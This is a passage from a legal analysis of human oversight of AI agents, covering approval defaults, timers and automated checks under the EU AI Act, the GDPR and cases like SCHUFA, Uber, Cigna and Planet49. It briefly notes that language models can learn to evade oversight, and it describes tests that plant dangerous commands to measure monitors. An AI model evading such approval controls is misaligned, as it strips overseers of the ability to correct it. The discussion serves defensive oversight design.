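The broad reading suits approval defaults well because the provider fully controls them. A provider cannot control how tired the recruiter is, but it decides whether pressing Enter rejects fifty people. The phrase "appropriate and proportionate" seems to favour the provider, but here it also supports the broad reading. Requiring a provider to redesign its ranking model for a small gain in the recruiter's attention might be disproportionate, whereas leaving the button unselected would take the provider almost no work and add one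 click per batch for the recruiter.

However, Laux and Ruschemeier do not apply this argument consistently. Later in the article, they write that the Act "unnecessarily limits" measures against automation bias to those that raise awareness, and they look to technical standards to fill the gap. There would be no gap to fill if the Act already demanded effective measures of every kind. The broad reading is stronger if it starts from paragraph 1's requirement of effective oversight and treats awareness of automation bias as one component. A preselected button can then count against the provider even if it works mainly through the default effect.

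The broad reading also lacks a threshold for how many mistaken rejections a recruiter must catch before oversight counts as effective. It might be half of them, or just more than the recruiter would catch with a differently designed screen. A regulator could avoid choosing a number by comparing designs. If recruiters catch clearly more mistakes when nothing is preselected, and the change is easy to make, the provider would need a good reason to keep the preselection. This modest version of the broad reading is probably the easiest to defend. It requires providers to test and justify the default, but does not forbid preselection in general.

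Asking too much of the recruiter is also a risk. Nannini and colleagues cite a legal analysis of Article 14 by Fink, who warns that the overseer can become a "liability sponge" and take the blame for failures they could not realistically prevent. As Nannini and colleagues summarise it, the more an organisation relies on oversight, the weaker its other safeguards may become. A recruiter who clicks fifty separate buttons is easier to blame than one who presses Enter once, but may not have examined the applications any better. Fink's warning is a reason to judge a prompt by the mistakes people catch with it and to give little weight to the number of clicks.

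### Whether the cure produces over-correction

A provider that fears liability for over-reliance may make recruiters trust its agent too little. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that it could, for example, display doubts about the reliability of every output. Recruiters might then discount good recommendations along with bad ones. Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for a related tendency to trust an algorithm less than a human even when the algorithm is more accurate. The resulting mistakes harm the employer and may also harm applicants.

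Suppose that 5 of the 50 proposed rejections are mistaken. With "approve all" preselected, the recruiter sends all 50, including the 5 mistaken ones. With a warning beside every name, the recruiter overturns 20 rejections, including 4 of the 5 mistaken ones, which leads to 16 unnecessary interviews. If the employer can interview everyone, over-correction mainly costs it money. If it has only ten interview slots, the 16 weaker candidates compete with the four good ones, and some of those four may still not get an interview.

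Laux and Ruschemeier think the Act's focus on automation bias may reflect a choice to tolerate some human error as long as the machine does not end up making the decision. That choice fits the purpose of oversight, but it does not justify every intervention, because over-correction can itself violate an applicant's rights. If the agent recommends inviting a qualified candidate and a recruiter who has learned to distrust it says no, human control has not helped the candidate.

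The objection has limited force for approval defaults, though, because leaving both answers unselected does not imply that the agent is wrong. A screen that preselects "overturn all", or marks every proposal as doubtful, is much more likely to cause over-correction. The objection therefore supports neutral prompts but gives little reason to keep "approve all" preselected. Laux and Ruschemeier mention a more ambitious approach, in which the provider predicts how people will over- and under-correct and designs to minimize the expected harm from errors, but they think this goes beyond what the wording on awareness requires.

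### "Approve all", a timer and an automated check

A preselected "approve all" might satisfy Article 14 under the narrow reading if the provider adds a warning and lets the recruiter change individual decisions. It is hard to defend under the broad reading unless tests show that recruiters read the applications anyway.

The case against preselection is stronger than the case against batches, because some kinds of unfairness are visible only across a group. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from research by Langer and colleagues in which ten men and ten women apply, and four of the men and three of the women get interviews. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, below the imagined provider's fairness threshold of 80%. A recruiter who saw twenty separate prompts could easily miss that. A better screen might show the whole batch with its selection rates and then ask for individual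 decisions on the applicants near the cut-off. Nannini and colleagues similarly propose closer oversight in credit scoring when a score falls near the decision threshold.

With a timer, rejections go out after, say, thirty minutes unless the recruiter objects. Whether the Act allows this depends partly on whether it requires prior confirmation, and Nannini and colleagues conclude that it does so only in some cases. Outside biometric identification, this depends on the provider's risk assessment under Article 9. If an action can do irreversible harm, and the remaining risk would be unacceptable without prior approval, later review is not enough and the system needs a way for people to intervene in real time, such as a confirmation prompt. If the remaining risk is acceptable, the provider may let the agent go ahead. This interpretation comes from specialists in compliance and standards, and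 no court has adopted it, but it gives weight to the word "commensurate" in paragraph 3.

A rejection is partly reversible. An employer that reviews the list every evening, and writes again to anyone the agent rejected by mistake, might argue that it corrects errors while the job is still open. The argument fails if the agent fills the position the same afternoon, or if nobody does the review. Unlike the preselected button, which requires someone to press Enter, the timer can send rejections for weeks while the recruiter is on holiday. It is difficult to see how people can effectively oversee systems "during the period in which they are in use", as paragraph 1 requires, if the design does not require anyone to be present.

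Treating a recruiter's silence as refusal can protect applicants or harm them, depending on what the agent has proposed. If the agent proposes a batch of rejections and the recruiter doesn't respond, holding the batch keeps every applicant under consideration. But if it proposes interview invitations that lapse after thirty minutes, qualified applicants lose an interview when the recruiter doesn't respond. The provider therefore has to consider how silence affects applicants in each case, rather than assume that refusal is the safe default.

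Nannini and colleagues recommend that the software suspend only the steps that depend on the missing approval. The hiring agent could go on scheduling interviews for candidates the recruiter had already chosen while fifty rejections awaited approval. Employers are likely to reduce oversight if every unanswered prompt stops the whole process.

An automated check that replaces the recruiter does not satisfy Article 14 on either reading. Paragraph 1 requires oversight by natural persons, and a second model is not one, however accurate it is. However, in Anthropic's test, the automated check stopped far more of the planted dangerous commands than the human testers did. If hiring worked the same way, a provider that complied with Article 14 could protect applicants less well than one that did not.

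Hiring may not work the same way. A command that deletes a database is visibly dangerous, whereas a wrongful rejection may look just like a justified one. People also disagree about what counts as wrongful. In the example of the twenty applicants, an automated check would flag the batch because 75% is below the provider's 80% threshold. But the overseer has to consider EU discrimination law, which Laux and Ruschemeier describe as relying less on statistics than on context and judicial intuition. A batch could pass the threshold and still be unlawful, or fail it and be lawful.

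The Act leaves room for an automated check that assists the recruiter. The check could flag unusual rejections, warn when a selection rate drops or block the agent from sending anything without a recorded approval. The provider would have to consider what the check misses. If the check passes 5 names out of 50 to the recruiter and the agent rejects the other 45 automatically, nobody has looked at those 45, so the provider needs evidence that few of those rejections are mistaken.

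The email tool itself should block a rejection until the software around the agent has recorded a person's decision. Nannini and colleagues point out that language models can learn to evade oversight, from examples in their training data or because their training rewarded it, so an instruction such as "wait for the recruiter's approval" is not a reliable control.

### What standards and official guidance add

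Providers would normally look for this kind of detail in a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU has cited a standard in its Official Journal, a product that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The standard that will cover human oversight, prEN 18229-1, is still a draft.

In early 2026 the standard was still a working draft. It had not reached public enquiry, when outsiders can comment, and Nannini and colleagues report that its contents were confidential. The standards bodies were aiming to finish in the last quarter of the year. In May Gardhouse and Oueslati wrote that the standards for high-risk systems were delayed to late 2026, and urged the Commission to ensure that the drafters explain how human oversight should work for agents. In July the EU gave the delay as one of its reasons for amending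 the Act.

Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to the current state of research on automation bias, and preferably on all the biases that affect people who work with AI. Providers would then have to keep up as the evidence changed. They think testing every oversight arrangement would be ideal, but they expect little support for such an expensive rule and suggest a checklist verified by psychologists instead. Such a checklist could easily include an item on preselected answers.

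An international standard, ISO/IEC 42105, also covers human oversight of AI. National standards bodies began voting on a draft on 24 November 2025. It offers guidance, not requirements, so following it would not create a presumption of compliance with the Act. Nannini and colleagues criticise it for assuming a single system that presents separate outputs to a human reviewer, which does not describe agents that delegate work to each other. The assumption roughly fits a case with one hiring agent and one recruiter.

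Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), gives the most detailed official advice in a guide to human oversight dated 10 December 2025. The guide is not binding, and the agency planned to revise it once the EU had amended the Act. It distinguishes oversight before an action, in which a person validates each step, from oversight afterwards, in which the system acts and a person can reverse the result. For high-risk uses, AESIA usually recommends that a person validate each action, even when there are many. In its example of a system that proposes social aid for families, an official examines the applications one by one.

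By that standard, a timer that sends rejections would be a poor choice, and so would a single keystroke that approves decisions about fifty people. But the advice is in tension with the evidence on habituation, because people tend to pay less attention to each prompt as the number of prompts grows. AESIA acknowledges that a person often cannot intervene in every action because there are too many. If an employer follows the recommendation but its recruiter is hurried, it could end up with fifty unread approvals instead of one.

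AESIA's other main proposal, which addresses that problem more directly, is that providers build in a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces wrong outputs so that the deployer can see whether staff notice. The agency limits this to test environments, because planted errors in live use could cause real ones. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands worked in much the same way. A provider of hiring software could hide five well-qualified applicants among the proposed rejections in each of 20 test batches. Recruiters would review ten batches with "approve all" preselected and ten with nothing selected. If they caught 30 of the 50 planted rejections with nothing selected but only 10 of 50 with "approve all" preselected, the provider would struggle to describe the preselected version as effective oversight.

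AESIA also advises that the system record what it proposed and what the person finally did, which would show how often recruiters depart from the agent's list. Its guide gives no advice on preselected buttons or timers. AESIA asks the provider to build mechanisms for both prior and later oversight and lets the deployer choose between them, but it doesn't recommend which should be on by default.

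## Cases on human approval that is only a formality

Article 14's duties for hiring agents start in December 2027, but EU data protection law already limits what an employer may leave to such an agent. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". An employer with an "approve all" button could argue that the decision was not solely automated because a recruiter pressed the button. Companies have made similar arguments in courts in Luxembourg, Amsterdam and California. The argument failed in Luxembourg and Amsterdam, and in California it has not ended the case.

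### When a decision is "solely" automated

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only when a decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal effects for a person or affects them in a similarly significant way. A rejected job application should meet the last condition easily, since the GDPR's recitals give "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example. Most of what a coding agent or a shopping assistant does falls outside the rule, because deleting a file or ordering shoes is not a decision about a person.

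The GDPR permits solely automated decisions of this kind only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. An employer that relies on the contract or on consent must still let applicants put their case, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR prohibits such decisions in principle, even if the person affected never invokes the prohibition.

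The rule can still cover a decision that a human has signed. European data protection authorities interpret "solely" to mean without meaningful human involvement. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch commentary, summarises their guidelines as requiring involvement that is more than symbolic and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Review by a conscientious recruiter who has no power to depart from the agent's list would therefore not be enough.

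### A credit score that counted as the decision

Lawyers usually call *OQ v Land Hessen* the SCHUFA case, after the German company that sold the credit score at issue. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers, the lenders, made the actual decisions.

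The Court of Justice disagreed. It read "decision" broadly, so that the term can include calculating a score. The German court that referred the case had found that the bank refused a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. On those facts, the score itself significantly affected the applicant. The Court also worried that counting only the bank's refusal would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring and the bank generally could not. The Court therefore held that calculating the score is an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, and left the German court to decide whether national law authorised the practice.

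Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal commentary, points out that this result depended on a factual finding about how lenders used the scores. The Court relied on how often bank employees followed the score, and did not examine how long they spent on an application or what they saw on their screens. That frequency is an awkward test of human involvement, because someone who studies every file will also follow an accurate recommendation almost every time.

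However, the Court's reasoning was tied to a situation with three parties, where the company that knew how the score worked was not the company that refused the loan. A recruitment platform that scores applicants and sells the ranking to employers is in a similar position. If those employers reject nearly everyone with a low score, the platform may itself be making the decisions, even if the employers' recruiters approve each one. The judgment fits less well when an employer runs a hiring agent on its own applicants. The dispute would then more likely be about the recruiter's role, as it was about the reviewers' role in the Uber case.

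### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, the drivers received a notice but had no personal contact with Uber and no chance to give their side. Uber replied that people on its risk team in Kraków had manually investigated each case after receiving a signal of possible fraud.

The court of first instance accepted that humans had been involved, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding in April 2023, according to Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who assisted the drivers. The appeal court held that Uber had not shown the reviews to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". It had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a driver after a temporary block and used that conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent.

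The court found that Uber had failed to prove that the Kraków team's work made a difference, not that the team never looked at the cases. This is probably the most important part of the judgment for an employer. The employer holds the records of how its recruiters work, and it may lose if those records do not show real review, even if a recruiter was present.

The drivers asked for information, not for the return of their accounts. The court read the GDPR's right to an explanation narrowly, as covering only solely automated decisions, so its finding about the reviewers largely determined whether the drivers would get an explanation. Metikoš criticises that reading because an algorithm can be crucial even when a person makes the final decision, and prefers the broader view Austria's data protection authority took in 2020. Under the narrow reading, a company also benefits from adding a reviewer,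 since real human involvement frees it from both the prohibition and the duty to explain.

Across this case and two linked ones, which also involved the ride service Ola Cabs, the court granted most of the requests and refused one driver's. In October 2023 a lower court ordered Uber to pay two drivers €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands*. The penalties were for failing to disclose information as ordered, not for automating the decisions. A newer collective claim by the foundation WIE International alleges that Uber sets drivers' pay and allocates rides with no human involvement.

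### Cigna and the 1.2-second denials

The American case most often compared with "approve all" concerns Cigna, a large health insurer. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims*, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported that company doctors rejected claims without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told them. Patients sued Cigna a few months later.

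They allege that a system called PxDx compares claims with preset criteria and lets doctors deny them in batches of hundreds or thousands. According to the complaint, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* quotes the company's argument that the lawsuits rest on a "fundamental misunderstanding" of the review process.

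The main ruling so far is *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), from the US District Court for the Eastern District of California. On a motion to dismiss, a court generally assumes that the allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a breach of the law. The six plaintiffs had mixed results.

| Claim | Allowed to proceed | Dismissed, with permission to amend |
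|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denial of benefits | nobody | all six plaintiffs |
| Breach of fiduciary duty under federal benefits law | Dababneh, Rentsch, Abbas | Kisting-Leung, Thornhill, Bredlow |
| Breach of California's unfair competition law | Dababneh, Abbas | Kisting-Leung, Thornhill, Bredlow, Rentsch |

The first claim failed because the plaintiffs had not identified the terms of their insurance plans that entitled them to payment. The other two were about how Cigna made its decisions. According to the plaintiffs, their plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because the plaintiffs' own complaint described doctors using the system. The court held that Cigna could not reasonably interpret the promise as allowing an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

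The unfair competition claim relies on a California statute that allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to refuse care on medical grounds. The court reasoned that, on the facts alleged, the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request and could not even have overseen the algorithm in that time.

The court has not decided whether Cigna's doctors worked that way, whether PxDx made the decisions, or whether Cigna should have paid any of the claims. As of late August 2026, it also had not ruled on whether the case could go ahead as a class action. The parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026) from that month describes depositions as still under way and names only Dababneh and Rentsch as plaintiffs. It proposes a March 2027 deadline for the last brief on class certification. The schedule then in force set the trial for November 2027.

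The ruling carries over to hiring only in part. The Cigna plans and the California statute require a qualified person to make the decision, whereas Article 22 applies only if no person was meaningfully involved. A doctor who skimmed each file for thirty seconds might breach the requirement in the plans and the statute without bringing the decision under Article 22.

The remedy in the American case, however, could go further than the Uber judgment, which led only to disclosure. The court held that federal benefits law allows an injunction against unlawful ways of handling claims, so if the plaintiffs won, an injunction could change the batch approval process itself.

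Three plaintiffs lost both claims about the process because a Cigna medical officer stated that PxDx had not handled their cases, and they had no evidence that it had. A rejected job applicant could face the same difficulty, because the applicant has to show that the agent proposed the rejection before arguing about how the recruiter used "approve all".

### Newer definitions in the UK and California

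Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. A hiring agent that ranks applicants is profiling them, so the employer would need to show what the recruiter added to the ranking.

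The Act also changes the legal consequences when the recruiter adds nothing to the decision. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, a more permissive system based on safeguards has replaced a general prohibition with narrow exceptions since 5 February 2026. A British employer whose recruiter approved every batch unread would therefore not usually break the law merely by automating the rejections. It would break the law if it used the recruiter's click as a reason not to offer the safeguards, such as the chance to contest the decision and have a person reconsider it.

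On 31 March 2026 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened a consultation on updated guidance. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions in the public sector, advises that human review should be timely, meaningful and competent, and more than a token gesture. People could still disagree about whether reviewing a screen of fifty names meets that standard.

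Ministers could settle that argument by regulation. The UK's parallel rules for law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), as amended by the 2025 Act, let the government specify which cases do or do not count as meaningful involvement, and the Act's general rules contain a similar power. A regulation could state, for example, that a single keystroke covering fifty applicants does not count, which would bring UK law close to regulating an approval default explicitly.

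California's test is more concrete. Under regulations that the California Privacy Protection Agency finalised in 2025, human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the system's output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The rules cover hiring, and they gave businesses already using such systems until 1 January 2027 to comply with duties that include notifying people and, with some exceptions, letting them opt out. A well-trained recruiter who is free to overturn any rejection still does not meet the analysis requirement if they press Enter without opening the application.

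The EU may loosen its own rule. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed. The new text would also clarify that such a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. The proposal is separate from the AI Act amendments that the EU adopted in July 2026, and it would take effect only if the European Parliament and the Council adopt it. It would not define human involvement, so disputes over symbolic review would continue. But employers would have less reason to pretend that a recruiter had made the decision, because they could more easily defend an openly automated rejection.

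### What a preselected "approve all" would prove

Preselecting "approve all" does not by itself turn a reviewed decision into an automated one. If the recruiter has read all fifty applications and agrees with the agent, pressing Enter records the recruiter's own decision. A recruiter who clicks "reject" fifty times without reading anything has contributed nothing to the decisions, even though no answer was preselected. Whether Article 22 applies depends on what the recruiter did before clicking, and the GDPR does not prescribe a screen layout.

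The default affects what the employer can prove. Suppose an applicant complains, and the employer produces a log showing that a recruiter approved the batch. If nothing was preselected and the recruiter had to decide on each name, the log at least shows fifty separate choices. If "approve all" was preselected, the log would look the same whether the recruiter read everything, read nothing or pressed Enter by accident. Uber lost because it could not show what its reviewers contributed, and an employer that chooses this default is more likely to have the same problem.

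Other facts could then strengthen the applicant's case. A recruiter who spends one minute on a batch of fifty spends 1.2 seconds on each person, the same as the average alleged against Cigna. The employer may have set a target that allows no more time, or the screen may show only names, with the applications two clicks away. A court that found all of this would have good grounds to treat the rejections as solely automated. The employer would be in breach unless it had both a valid exception for such decisions and the required safeguards, and the preselected button would be part of the evidence.

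A court or regulator could therefore order the employer to reconsider or explain the rejections without requiring a change to the approval button. The order would normally bind the employer, because Article 22 applies to whoever is responsible for the decision. The company that designed the screen and sold it to hundreds of other employers could leave the default unchanged. Article 14 of the AI Act applies to providers, so it is better suited to changing the product.

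Some other defaults are much clearer cases. If rejections go out after thirty minutes unless the recruiter objects, and the recruiter never opened the list, no person took part in those decisions. The same is true if an automated check approves the batch in the recruiter's place. In both cases the employer would need one of Article 22's exceptions. It could not rely on the recruiter's right to intervene, because the recruiter could have reviewed the decisions but did not.

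### When reviewers sometimes refuse

A company in Uber's position would have a better defence if its reviewers had sometimes overruled the software. Overruling it shows that reviewers have the authority to change a decision and at least occasionally use it. The Amsterdam court looked for this kind of concrete example and did not find one.

How much a reviewer's refusals prove depends on how many cases the reviewer opened. Suppose a hiring agent proposes 2,000 rejections in a month and the recruiter overturns 60, or 3%. If the recruiter opened nearly all the applications, the 97% approval rate is no sign of carelessness. But if the recruiter opened only 100, including the 60 overturned, nobody reviewed the other 1,900. Article 22 protects each person against a decision about them, so those 1,900 applicants can argue that careful review of other people's applications did not help them.

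The applicants could also cite SCHUFA, since 97% is arguably "almost all cases". The employer would answer that the Court of Justice was considering a score that one company sold to another. It would add that if a high rate of agreement were enough, accurate software would always count as the decision-maker, however carefully people checked it. That answer is persuasive for applications the employer can show the recruiter read, but much weaker for the 1,900 that nobody opened.

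For those decisions, the employer could accept that they were automated and argue that it could not have hired anyone otherwise. Under the present Article 22, it would have to explain why a recruiter could not have read the applications and show that it had offered the rejected applicants human intervention and a way to contest the result. An employer that had always described its process as human review is unlikely to have offered these.

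## Pre-ticked boxes in European law

Uber lost in Amsterdam partly because it could not prove what its reviewers had contributed. Similarly, under EU law, a business that needs a person's consent to use their data or charge them for an extra must get it through something the person does. A box the business ticked in advance is not enough. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) reached this position in three rulings between 2012 and 2020, about travel insurance, advertising cookies and copies of identity cards. None of them involved an AI agent, but a pre-ticked "always allow" box, or a timer that treats silence as approval, looks a lot like what the court rejected.

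### Travel insurance added to the bill

The website ebookers.com sold flights to customers in Germany. After a customer chose a flight, a panel headed "your current travel costs" listed the fare, the taxes and fees, and the price of cancellation insurance, which the site had added automatically. A notice at the bottom of the page explained how to opt out. A customer who did not opt out paid a single sum, and ebookers.com passed the premium to a separate insurer.

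A federation of German consumer organisations sued under an EU regulation on air fares, which allows optional price supplements only on an "opt-in" basis. It won in the first court. On appeal, the German judges asked the CJEU whether the opt-in rule also covers a service provided by somebody other than the airline.

In *ebookers.com Deutschland* (2012), the CJEU held that the opt-in rule for flight extras covers insurance even when another company supplies it. The rule is meant to stop sellers from inducing customers to buy things they don't need for the flight, unless the customers expressly choose them. Sellers could easily avoid the rule if it depended on which company supplied the insurance. The rule applied because ebookers.com offered the insurance in connection with the flight, during the booking. It would also apply to a travel site that sold flights through its own AI agent.

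The court also noted that the rule on air fares matches a more general one, Article 22 of the Consumer Rights Directive (unrelated to Article 22 of the GDPR). It requires traders to seek the consumer's express consent to any payment on top of the price for their main obligation. If a trader instead infers consent from a default option that the consumer had to reject, the consumer is entitled to a refund of that payment. The consumer does not have to show that the default misled them or that they would have refused the extra if asked.

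The UK kept this rule after it left the EU. In 2026 its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) acted against Marks Electrical, an appliance retailer that had preselected paid options for taking away the old appliance and unwrapping the new one. The CMA cut the £1.2 million penalty by 40% to £720,000 because the company cooperated and settled early. Marks Electrical also had to refund about £600,000 to nearly 40,000 customers, about £15 each. The law firm Lewis Silkin points out in *Don't get boxed in* (2026) that such cases are fairly easy to police, since an official can often find the preselected extra just by going through the checkout.

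### A lottery, a cookie and two boxes

In September 2013 Planet49, an online gaming company, ran a promotional lottery on a German website. Entrants typed in their name and address and saw two checkboxes. Ticking the first, which was empty, gave consent to advertising from the company's sponsors and was required to enter. The second, which was already ticked, allowed Planet49 to set cookies, small files used to track the entrant's behaviour on advertising partners' websites. Entrants could clear that box and still take part.

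The same consumer federation asked for an injunction. The Higher Regional Court in Frankfurt accepted the second box because the text was easy enough to read and users would realise that they could clear the tick. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the CJEU whether consent is valid if the user must clear a ticked box to refuse it.

In *Planet49* (2019), the CJEU held that a user does not validly consent to cookies by leaving a pre-ticked box ticked. EU law requires the user to have "given" consent, and the data protection directive in force in 2013 defined consent as an "indication" of the person's wishes. Both words suggest that the person does something. The history of the cookie rule supported the same reading, because the rule originally gave users only a right to refuse, which legislators replaced with a requirement of consent in 2009.

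The court also considered it practically impossible to establish objectively whether someone who left the tick in place had agreed to anything. The person might not have read the text beside the box, or might not have noticed the box at all. This answers the Frankfurt court's argument, because a user's ability to clear the tick does not show that the user decided to keep it.

Planet49 also argued that entrants had consented to cookies by clicking the button to participate. The CJEU disagreed because consent has to be specific. Clicking the button showed that people wanted to enter the lottery, and a company cannot infer consent to cookies from that.

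The GDPR had replaced the old directive by the time of the judgment, and the court found the GDPR's definition of consent even stricter. Article 4(11) requires a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of the person's wishes, through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Recital 32, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, excludes "silence, pre-ticked boxes or inactivity" as forms of consent.

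According to the judgment, the cookie rule covers any information on a person's device, personal or not, and protects people who use the device for work as well as for private purposes. The rule exempts access that is strictly necessary for a service the user has explicitly requested. A coding agent that reads project files to fix a bug probably qualifies for that exemption. If the agent's maker also wanted to collect the files for market research, it would need the user's consent, which a pre-ticked box would not provide.

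The court also held that people must be told how long the cookies will operate and whether third parties can access them, because otherwise they cannot easily work out what they are agreeing to. An "always allow" option for that kind of data collection would need the same explanation.

### A box that the sales staff ticked

Orange România, a mobile phone company, kept copies of its customers' identity documents. Its contracts included a clause stating that the customer had been informed of this and agreed. In many contracts, sales staff had ticked the box beside the clause before the customer signed. Customers who objected could still get a contract, but they first had to sign a separate form recording their refusal. In March 2018 Romania's data protection authority fined the company and ordered it to destroy the copies.

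Orange argued that its staff explained the copying, asked each customer for consent and ticked the box only after the customer had agreed out loud. Oral consent can be valid under the GDPR, so if this account was true, the customers had consented and the tick only recorded that.

The CJEU's *Orange România* (2020) left open whether those conversations took place. It held that Orange had to prove consent, and that the contracts could not prove it. The customers had apparently not ticked the box themselves, so the tick was no evidence of what they wanted. Their signatures were not enough either without something to confirm that they had read and taken in the clause. The court left further investigation to the judges in Bucharest.

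The court gave two other reasons why such a contract may not prove consent. The wording could mislead customers into thinking they had to accept the copying to get a phone contract, and the separate form could discourage them from refusing. The court said that a company that needs active consent cannot require customers to actively refuse.

### Why the uncertainty counts against the business

The rulings on cookies and identity cards depend on both the rule that consent requires an act by the person and the rule that the business must prove the act took place. Each rule would protect customers less without the other. For example, if customers had to prove that they had not agreed, a pre-ticked box would usually favour the business, because a customer who overlooked it would have no evidence of that.

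Suppose 1,000 people enter a lottery like Planet49's and 900 leave the second box ticked. Perhaps 200 of them read the text and were happy with the cookies, while the other 700 were in a hurry or never saw the box. The company's records would show 900 identical entries, so it could not tell which 200 people had agreed. It would therefore have valid consent from none of the 900, even the 200 who agreed. If the box started empty and 200 people ticked it, the company would have fewer ticked boxes but would know who had consented.

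People can tick an empty box without reading the text next to it, so a tick is weak evidence that they understood the text. But they must at least have noticed the box, which no one can infer when the box was ticked in advance.

The act also has to concern the matter in dispute. Clicking to enter a lottery was not specific consent to cookies. In Orange's case, the clause on copying did not appear to stand out from the rest of the contract, and the CJEU left the Romanian court to assess whether signing the whole contract could show specific consent to the copying. For an approval prompt, this means looking at exactly what the person was responding to when they clicked.

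### Default settings for personal data

The GDPR also has a rule about defaults that does not depend on consent. Article 25(2) requires the controller, whoever decides how and why to process personal data, to ensure that by default it processes only the data each purpose needs. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, defines a default as the "pre-existing or preselected value of a configurable setting" in *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default*. That definition would fit the mode in which an agent's session starts.

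The rule covers how much data the controller collects, what it does with the data, how long it keeps them and who can see them. If a hiring agent needs only applicants' CVs, it should not search their social media accounts by default. The rule can therefore restrict what an agent reads or stores, but it is much less useful against a preselected "approve all" button, because sending fifty rejections may involve no more data than sending one.

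Article 25(2) comes closest to regulating an approval default when an agent publishes something. It prohibits making personal data accessible to an indefinite number of people without the intervention of the individual concerned. If a writing assistant posts a user's draft memoir on the open web after thirty seconds of silence, the user could have intervened but did not. A company might defend the timer because the EDPB describes the duty as giving people the possibility to intervene, and accepts privacy settings as one way of doing that. The timer is harder to reconcile with the article's own wording, which refers to intervention and not to the possibility of it.

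The individual concerned is the person whose data the agent publishes, who may not be the person using the agent. If a developer approves a command that uploads a file of customer addresses to a public website, the customers have not intervened, however carefully the developer read the prompt.

The duty falls on the controller, which is often the business that uses the product rather than the company that designed it. The EDPB advises controllers that buy off-the-shelf software to switch off functions that have no legal basis or do not fit their purposes. So an employer could not excuse a hiring agent's excessive data collection by saying that the product came with those settings.

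### "Always allow purchases"

In the invented example of the shopping assistant, the set-up screen has a pre-ticked box marked "always allow purchases", and the consumer clicks "continue". Planet49's page likewise combined a button for what the person came to do with a pre-ticked box about something else. On the CJEU's reasoning, clicking "continue" shows that the consumer wanted to set up the assistant, but leaving the box ticked is not evidence that they agreed to always allow purchases. Whether that reasoning decides the case depends on what the company uses the tick for.

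If the box also allows the company to share the consumer's purchase history with advertisers, and the company relies on consent for that, *Planet49* applies directly. Some other uses of data do not require consent. The GDPR permits processing that is necessary to perform a contract with the person, so the assistant can normally pass on a delivery address for shoes the consumer has ordered, whether or not the box is ticked.

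The company might also use the box to charge for an extra, such as faster ordering for €4 a month on top of the basic subscription. Article 22 of the Consumer Rights Directive would then entitle the consumer to a refund. The CMA's guidance on the equivalent British rule, *Getting consent for additional charges when selling online*, bans both pre-ticked boxes and "other forms of automatic opt-in" for paid extras, so replacing the tick with a switch that starts on would not avoid the ban.

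The shoes themselves are a more difficult case because their price is what the shop charges for its main obligation, delivering them, and not an extra on top of another price. The consumer's lawyer could cite *ebookers.com*, where the CJEU refused to let protection depend on which company supplied the service. But the insurance in that case was added to a flight the customer had chosen, whereas here only the assistant chose the main purchase. Jakubek (2026), in *The Legal Uncertainty of the Regulatory Regime Governing Online Choice Architecture*, a master's thesis on EU consumer law, finds that Article 22 offers more certainty than the rules on other manipulative designs but is limited to additional costs. The consumer would probably do better to argue that they never authorised the order, or to rely on the separate EU rule that an online order button must make the duty to pay clear.

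### Buttons, timers and an agent that ticks boxes

A pre-ticked "always allow" box can also appear inside an ordinary approval prompt. For example, an agent asks to open one folder, the user clicks "approve", and a ticked box underneath extends the approval to every folder from then on. Where the law requires consent for that access, the click is good evidence that the user agreed to the first folder but no evidence that they agreed to the others. This default is more similar to Planet49's than any other that agents might use.

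A highlighted "approve" button differs from a pre-ticked box because the user still has to press it. None of the three rulings treats a bright colour as a reason to disregard a click, and a complaint about the colour belongs mainly under the bans on manipulative design. Preselecting "approve" is more doubtful, because a developer who is typing when the prompt appears may press Enter to finish a line and approve the action by accident. The GDPR requires an unambiguous indication of the person's wishes, and a log of the keystroke would not show whether the developer meant to approve the action or finish the line.

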